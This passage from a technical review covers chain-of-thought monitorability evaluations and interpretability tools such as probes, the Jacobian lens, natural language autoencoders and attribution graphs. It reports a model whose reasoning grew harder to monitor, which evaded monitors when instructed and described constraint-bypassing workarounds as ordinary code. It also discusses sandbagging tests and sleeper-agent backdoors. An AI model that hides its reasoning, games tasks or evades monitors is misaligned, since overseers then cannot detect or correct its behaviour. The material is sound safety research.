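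Models were easier to monitor when OpenAI set them to reason for longer. Reinforcement learning made little difference. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed about the same. OpenAI noted that it had looked at only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

To study how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100, applied reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and compared the models at equal ability. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen before it writes anything. A small model reasoning at length could nearly match the ability of a large model reasoning briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, using the small model takes more compute per answer and loses a little ability, which OpenAI calls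 a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

OpenAI also asked the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. This gave the monitor more reasoning to read and generally improved its judgments, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply to the follow-up and not the reasoning behind it. The models apparently revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user, though OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

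### Noise and doubtful labels

In April 2026, OpenAI released most of its evaluation datasets and changed how it selects questions for intervention tests. The original method kept every question where the hint seemed to have any positive effect. About half of useless hints look slightly effective by chance, so the monitor was penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist.

The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether a question qualifies and the other 12 to compute the score. A question qualifies only if the hint's effect in the first group is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Because the score comes from separate runs, a chance result that qualifies a question can't also exaggerate the hint's effect in the score.

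This change removed one alarming result, an apparent fall in monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) during a large reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues now attribute the fall to noise, because the hints had almost stopped having an effect and there was little sandbagging for the monitor to find. With the new method, fewer than 10% of questions qualified from about step 600, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

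The stricter rule also excludes weaker but real influences. If a hint raises how often the model gives the hinted answer from 20% to 40%, the standard error with 18 runs per condition is about 0.15, so the measured effect would have to exceed 0.29 to pass. Most such hints would fail. The rule can also select different questions for different models, because a hint that sways one model may not sway another. A difference between two models' scores may then partly reflect which questions were selected.

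False alarms are hard to measure in process evaluations. A model that got a problem wrong may still have tried one of the listed solutions, so researchers lack a clean set of cases in which the monitor should find nothing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which compares 12 models, reports only the true positive rate for these evaluations.

Outcome-property evaluations test most directly for misbehaviour, but they need correct labels. If a supposedly impossible coding task has an honest solution, the evaluation will wrongly label a model that finds it as cheating and penalise a monitor that correctly clears the model. Intervention evaluations avoid this problem, but they mainly measure how openly a model discloses influences on its answer, and a model that readily mentions a hint in its reasoning may be less open about sabotage.

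### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the new model's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody told the models to hide anything in these tests. Sol served as the monitor for both itself and Astra.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
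|---|---|
| Prompt and reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Prompt, actions and outputs | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning often lacked the evidence the monitor needed, and was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. In three environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. It remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those two, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that seemed independent of the intervention.

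On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint. This wording also made Astra's text less useful to the monitor, though OpenAI does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

A higher g-mean² doesn't necessarily mean a more honest model, and the improvement in the second row only partly reflects greater honesty. In two environments, Astra's final answers did acknowledge the planted influence more often. In a third, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid this less well. In a fourth, the difference came mostly from two cases in which the monitor had misjudged Sol.

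The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra solves competition maths problems without written reasoning. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for a problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

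Such estimates are also hard to make when a model solves nearly everything in the test set. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had too few long problems, so it added imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. The exact multiple is therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra could do far more without reasoning than earlier models. Some of those tests required the model to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't have moved its reasoning into the answer. Claude models also did well on multiplication without written steps in the filler experiments of Baherwani and colleagues.

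When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but apparently not on tasks that it could complete only by writing out its reasoning. The working-memory argument predicts this limit, which offers less protection as fewer tasks require written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. If those flags came from monitors that read the reasoning, some of the drop could be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

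### Possible causes

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative by training on it directly. Penalising the model for bad thoughts can remove the words that reveal bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra was not under significant pressure of this kind.

Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. A penalty on length could lead a model to skip important steps. If developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the exploits that remain after several training runs would tend to be those the monitor fails to detect, even if no reward ever depended on the reasoning.

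A third possible cause is that models are becoming able to do more in a single pass. If the layers can do more before the model writes a token, fewer tasks need the text as working memory. OpenAI found that this ability grew together with Astra's control over its written reasoning, meaning how well it follows instructions about the reasoning's form or content. In the UK institute's test, Astra followed such an instruction in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra's control increased markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models.

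If a model has more control over its written reasoning, that reasoning could be less trustworthy, but control isn't a measure of monitorability. For example, a model that can write its reasoning in lower case on request may still reveal why it chose an answer. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the types of instruction and evaluation.

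Architecture could matter more than any of these, because it determines how much computation fits between two tokens. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. If a 34-layer model ran its layers four times, it could run 136 layer steps in sequence before writing each token. Latent-reasoning models go further by carrying intermediate results forward as vectors instead of words. With either design, a model can do more of a long chain of reasoning without writing it down.

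It is disputed whether Astra's design makes its reasoning harder to monitor. According to *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, the model uses a technique called recurrent depth, and OpenAI maintains that the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to it, which the post's author doubts. In the system card, OpenAI writes that it is quite confident that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating what does. A convincing test would be to train two models that differ only in recurrence and compare them at equal ability, much as OpenAI did for model size. Without such a test, outsiders can't separate the effect of the design from that of greater capability.

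### Training for monitorability

Training can also increase monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracked g-mean² in two models during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to the paper, monitorability can emerge from such training without being its goal, which fits the early rise in OpenAI's two runs. Together with Astra, these results suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model and the stage of training.

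*Learning to Be Monitored* (October 2026) makes monitorability an aim of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. It compares the same model on the same problem with and without a planted influence, and the monitor has to detect the outcomes that the influence caused. Influences that change the model's reasoning but leave the outcome the same don't count, so a model could improve on this measure and still omit many things that shaped its reasoning. Disclosing a planted hint is also very different from disclosing misbehaviour that other parts of training punish.

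Such training puts direct pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI has tried to avoid. After Astra, however, it is looking for training schemes that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor finds its reasoning informative could teach it to write confessions that sound convincing whether or not they are true. As a partial safeguard, researchers can plant influences such as hints, measure how much each one changed the answers, and withhold the reward when the model blames a hint that had no effect. This check only covers influences that researchers thought to plant.

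## Reading concepts from a model's activations

When a model answers the spider prompt with only "8", a monitor has no written reasoning to read, but researchers have several tools for turning the model's activations into words. The simplest tool checks for one concept that a person chose in advance, and the most elaborate writes whole paragraphs. More expressive tools can report things nobody thought to look for, but they can also produce claims that the activations don't support.

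### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe for spiders, a researcher collects texts that involve a spider and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation h at a chosen layer. A linear probe then computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where training sets W and b, and g turns the resulting score into a prediction, such as a probability. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activation points along it.

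The typical error in probing is to mistake a pattern the classifier learned for one the activations encode. Activations have so many dimensions that a classifier can often fit meaningless labels. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called selectivity. If a spider probe scores 94% and the control scores 90%, selectivity is only 4 points, which is weak evidence that the activations encode the property. A control score of 55% would give a selectivity of 39 points, which is good evidence.

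Nonlinear probes can read more complicated patterns but make this error more likely. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because it may be there in a form the probe can't read.

Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses what the probe found. It removes the probe's direction w from the activation:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing information from a model's activations makes the model do worse at a task, that information probably contributed to its performance, unless the removal also damaged something else. If performance doesn't change, the model may hold the same information in another place.

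A probe used only for detection can work well without any such test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular year. MacDiarmid's team took the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". The resulting direction ranked a triggered prompt above a normal one more than 99% of the time, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But the activations for triggered and normal prompts were so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them, so the result doesn't show that the model was representing danger.

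### Reading a layer with the model's own vocabulary

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, scores every token in the vocabulary instead. It applies the model's final step to an earlier layer:

logits = U · norm(h)

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before U. The result is what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing.

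*J-Space* tried this on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of the layers examined, the top tokens were tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it represented concepts in the same way as the last one. This is roughly right for late layers, but for earlier ones the method can produce gibberish. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the network. When a prompt required the model to get from Mars to its colour, red, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58.

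The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning a translation for each layer:

logits = U(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. This makes the tuned lens the best of these tools at predicting the next token, but poor at finding the intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, it ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared lower in the list or not at all. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input, so it mostly predicted tokens that models often output regardless of the prompt.

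### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words a small change in an activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later. The Jacobian here is a matrix in which each entry gives how much one number at the final layer changes per small change in one number at an earlier layer.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever it is doing in that prompt. The team therefore averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

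J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers every position t and every position t′ at or after it. Including later positions matters because a model may need a concept well before it has any reason to say it. The readout is then

softmax(U · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

which differs from the logit lens only by the matrix J(l). Once somebody has computed that matrix, reading a layer takes a single extra multiplication. Even with 10 sequences, the J-lens recovered unspoken intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5 better than either older lens.

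On the Gemma prompt, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything relevant. At layer 25, the list shifted to "legs" and "claws".

It isn't obvious that averaging should work, since an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the averaged matrix responds to a direction v is a product of three quantities:

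‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how steady that effect is across later token positions (ρτ) and across contexts (ρc). If a is 4, ρτ is 0.9 and ρc is 0.5, the response is 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8. If the effect reverses from one context to the next, the response is almost zero, even if the effect is strong each time. The lens should therefore be good at finding concepts such as a document's topic, but it may miss a concept whose effect is different in every context.

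### Swapping a spider for an ant

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" that best fit the activation, allowing for the two vectors not being perpendicular. The new activation is

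h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of the spider vector and adds 4 of the ant vector. It leaves everything else in the activation as it was.

This swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. If the model had relied on a shortcut from webs to eight, replacing the spider should have made no difference. But the spider vector might itself contain a little of "8" and the ant vector a little of "6", so the researchers could have been swapping the answers by accident. To test this, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Across the prompts where swapping succeeded, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. So the model does appear to identify the spider first and use it to get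 the number of legs, although it may also have a weaker shortcut.

The method often fails. On 50 two-step factual prompts of this kind, with a random replacement from the same category, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another experiment, the team made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts about the country, including its capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept. Swaps of number words failed most often, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because their vectors poorly match what it uses.

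### Inside and outside the J-space

Only about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers. The J-space is the team's name for the set of activations that a small number of these vectors can combine to form. An activation's J-space component is the part that such a combination can account for. The team compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory, where information becomes available to many brain processes at once, but takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

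To check whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways without naming it, then subtracted the average for all concepts. About 10 to 15% of the variance of a typical concept vector lay inside the J-space. The researchers then swapped the parts inside and outside the J-space separately on 90 two-step prompts.

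| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60 |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 61 |
| The part outside the J-space | 28 |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped to their original values | 6 |

The smaller part had most of the effect. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the outside part works largely by changing the J-space in later layers. The clamp may exaggerate this, because it also preserves the original concept, which can shift the answer back toward the original one.

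Longer calculations show the same kind of intermediate result. Opus 4.5 answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, around layer 71. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching activations from other runs confirmed that each number affected the answer at these depths.

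Some calculations don't appear in the J-lens. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires tracking the line's length. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, it answered 46, numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The model evidently tracked the length in both cases but used the J-space only when it had to report the length.

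The team also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed on classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were acceptable English, finding answers in a given passage and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. But it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, and its accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero at the strongest setting.

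Performance fell on open trivia questions but not on multiple-choice exam questions, so the pattern doesn't follow difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, as one would expect if written text can serve as working memory.

### What the Jacobian lens misses

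The lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee's team extended it to whole words. They had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the activations just before the word would appear. Using these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, like the tuned lens, this version sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and compares it with the activation. One way to check this method is to keep the same candidates but substitute a different activation, which should change the ranking.

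Even a good readout only lists concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists at all.

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives useful readouts from about layer 38 to layer 92. In later layers it mostly shows the next token. In earlier layers its readouts are noise, perhaps because the model has not yet formed such concepts or because the lens can't read them. One experiment suggests that the model itself changes around layer 38. The team fed in a blend of two country names and measured, without using the lens, which country the activation resembled. In early layers it resembled both in proportion to the blend, but from around layer 38 it resembled one or the other.

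The J-space component also accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It still matters, as the swaps show, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can explain arbitrarily little or much of the variance. But the model also uses information in the remaining 90% or more, such as the line length, so it may be performing a computation that doesn't appear in the J-lens readout.

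Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to review the work. The reviewer found strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use, and considered the J-lens a useful but rough approximation of that store. With two colleagues, the reviewer reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 text sequences. But on some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so there is weaker evidence than in Anthropic's models that the concept swap doesn't simply swap the answer. The reviewer recommended the lens for suggesting explanations but was less convinced that it could confirm them, partly because nobody had measured how often it gives false alarms. The lens also doesn't show how the network computes the intermediate results it identifies.

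### From activations to sentences

A language model can describe an activation in full sentences, which can express more than a list of tokens. Barez and colleagues describe two early ways to do this. Patchscopes inserts the activation at the question mark in a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the model continues the pattern. The model was not trained to read transplanted activations, so it may describe them incorrectly. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples where the researchers know the answer because they wrote the original prompt. The trained model may infer the likely prompt and answer from that, which reveals little about what the model that produced the activation computed.

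A natural language autoencoder needs no such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the loss

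L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because the model has never received an activation as input. The team therefore starts by training both copies on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Then, during reinforcement learning, the verbalizer receives more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

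The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the loss and V is the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If V is 1.0 and L is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0. The starting summaries scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To test whether a description captured something the model was using, the team gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it finish the couplet. It normally ended with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation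 at that single token. One new ending was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit named no number, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. These tests are evidence only for the part of the description that the researchers edited.

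### Descriptions that reconstruct well and are false

Much of a typical description is wrong. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Haiku 4.5 checked descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations against the original texts and found support for about 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims that gave specific details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm them by other means, as they did when investigating why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian.

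These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the prompt with the prompt itself. There is nothing to compare with claims about what the model is planning or suspects, so the accuracy figures may not apply to them, though they are the claims an investigator most wants to rely on.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal is the problem. A description can be enough to recover an activation and still be wrong about it, just as a library shelf mark can be enough to find a book without indicating its subject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same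 activations.

In an independent study, Zhang and Turner tested the argument more directly. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only the starting summaries. The autoencoder explained 70% of the variance with normal summaries and 68% with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false, although a judge rated only 0.7% of the latter version's claims as true. Even with normal summaries, only 7.6% of the claims were rated true, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

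Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 steps. False claims can survive because they still vary with the input, which gives the reconstructor something to learn from. A few true details may also account for most of the variance explained. The false summaries nearly always quoted the last token correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, the part about that token, explained 67% of the variance. Zhang and Turner used one small, older model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 were far more accurate. But those descriptions explained less of the variance, about 61%, so variance explained is a poor guide to accuracy.

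Researchers disagree on whether further training makes the descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, but Zhang and Turner found that it rose as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports the same rise in three open models. The paper's modified method, Flow-NLA, limits the rise while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

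Another remedy is to stop relying on a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, because the two can adapt to each other's errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, using an independent reconstructor and newly trained probes on the same activation. A probe can check a claim only after someone has turned it into a labelled property, so researchers still need the descriptions to suggest what to test.

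## Tracing the steps of a computation inside the network

To find out how a network gets from "spider" to "eight", researchers have to divide it into parts that each do something understandable, then measure how those parts affect one another. The natural candidates are neurons, the units in the wide middle layer of each feed-forward block. Each neuron outputs a single number, so a researcher can collect the texts that make it highest and guess what the neuron detects.

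For years, this mostly failed. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to have several unrelated functions. In 2023, Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

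### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction involving many neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Since any one text involves few concepts, the overlaps between their directions cause little interference.

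Two neurons can hold three concepts this way, if somewhat crudely:

spider = (0.8, 0.6), France = (0.8, −0.6), chess = (−1, 0)

Five units of "spider" give the activation (4, 3), and five units of "France" give (4, −3). The first neuron outputs 4 in both cases, so it seems to respond to spiders and France for no reason. Only the two neurons together show which concept is present.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

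f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second charges for every unit of every feature, so that most features stay at zero.

Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above, λ is 0.2, and the activation is (4.1, 3.0). Five units of "spider" reconstruct it as (4, 3), with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 1.00, for a loss of 1.01. A perfect reconstruction needs 5.0625 units of "spider" and 0.0625 of "France". It has no error, but its penalty is 1.025, so the autoencoder gets a lower loss by leaving "France" out. This is correct if the extra 0.1 was noise, but a mistake if the text contained a faint reference to France.

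After training, researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Many features match recognisable concepts. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Dead features never activate, so they waste part of the dictionary, and other features duplicate each other. Features also split as the dictionary grows. A single feature for spiders might become separate ones for spiders in biology, in comics and in people's bathrooms, and the loss does not determine which division the model itself uses.

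Absorption is harder to notice. A dictionary may have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "spider". Training penalizes using both more than using one, so the spider feature can come to represent the initial S as well, and the general feature stays off for that word. Someone relying on the general feature would then see it work for most S words but fail on "spider" for no visible reason.

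Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random values, or seeds. A feature that appears in only one of them may reflect the autoencoder as much as the language model.

### From features to a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network, but it doesn't show how a feed-forward block, where much of the computation happens, turns its input into its output. A transcoder shows this by reading the block's input and predicting its output with a small number of active features.

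*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. A concept that the network passes from layer to layer can then be a single feature, whereas with a separate transcoder for each layer it would show up as a chain of near-copies.

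Write x(l) for the residual stream that the transcoder reads at layer *l*, and y(l) for the output of that layer's feed-forward block. The transcoder computes

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and passes the others through unchanged. The training loss is

Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

summed over layers and, in the second term, over features as well. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs hardly more than a fairly strong one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active features than the one in the simple autoencoder does.

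Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Substituting a transcoder for a model's feed-forward blocks produces a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to how the original works. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

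### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time to get closer to the original model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each feed-forward output and the transcoder's estimate. They add these differences back as error terms, which corrects every layer. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the denominators the network uses to rescale its vectors.

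The error terms guarantee that the resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

Freezing these parts makes the next step possible. Until a feature applies its threshold, its value is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. An attribution graph records those contributions. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

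A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes per unit of the source. Software finds w by working backwards from the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This uses a Jacobian, as the J-lens does, but one for a single prompt with the nonlinear parts held fixed.

In an invented example, one feature promotes the word "Austin" and has an activation threshold of 1. A Texas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0, and a capitals feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2. An error term subtracts 0.3. The total is 2.9, so the Austin feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 0.9, and the Austin feature would be inactive.

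A full graph is too large to read. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. It typically removes 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

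Researchers then group similar features by hand. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts. The team treated the three as one "supernode" because only the word's first letter mattered for this completion. Automatic grouping didn't work well enough, so the simplified diagrams depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

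The last step is to check the graph against the original model. The researchers typically set a group of features to the negative of its original value and see whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA", as the graph predicted.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that some of these checks can't fail. Their technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, and they chose their labels and groups before seeing the results.

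### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". As with the spider prompt, it could have done this by identifying the intermediate step, Texas, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote saying the name of a capital. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". A weaker path also goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

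Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less well into this circuit.

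The J-lens swaps gave similar evidence for an intermediate concept. The graph also shows where the concept came from and what it combined with. In this case, it shows that the model separately determined which state the question was about and what kind of answer to give.

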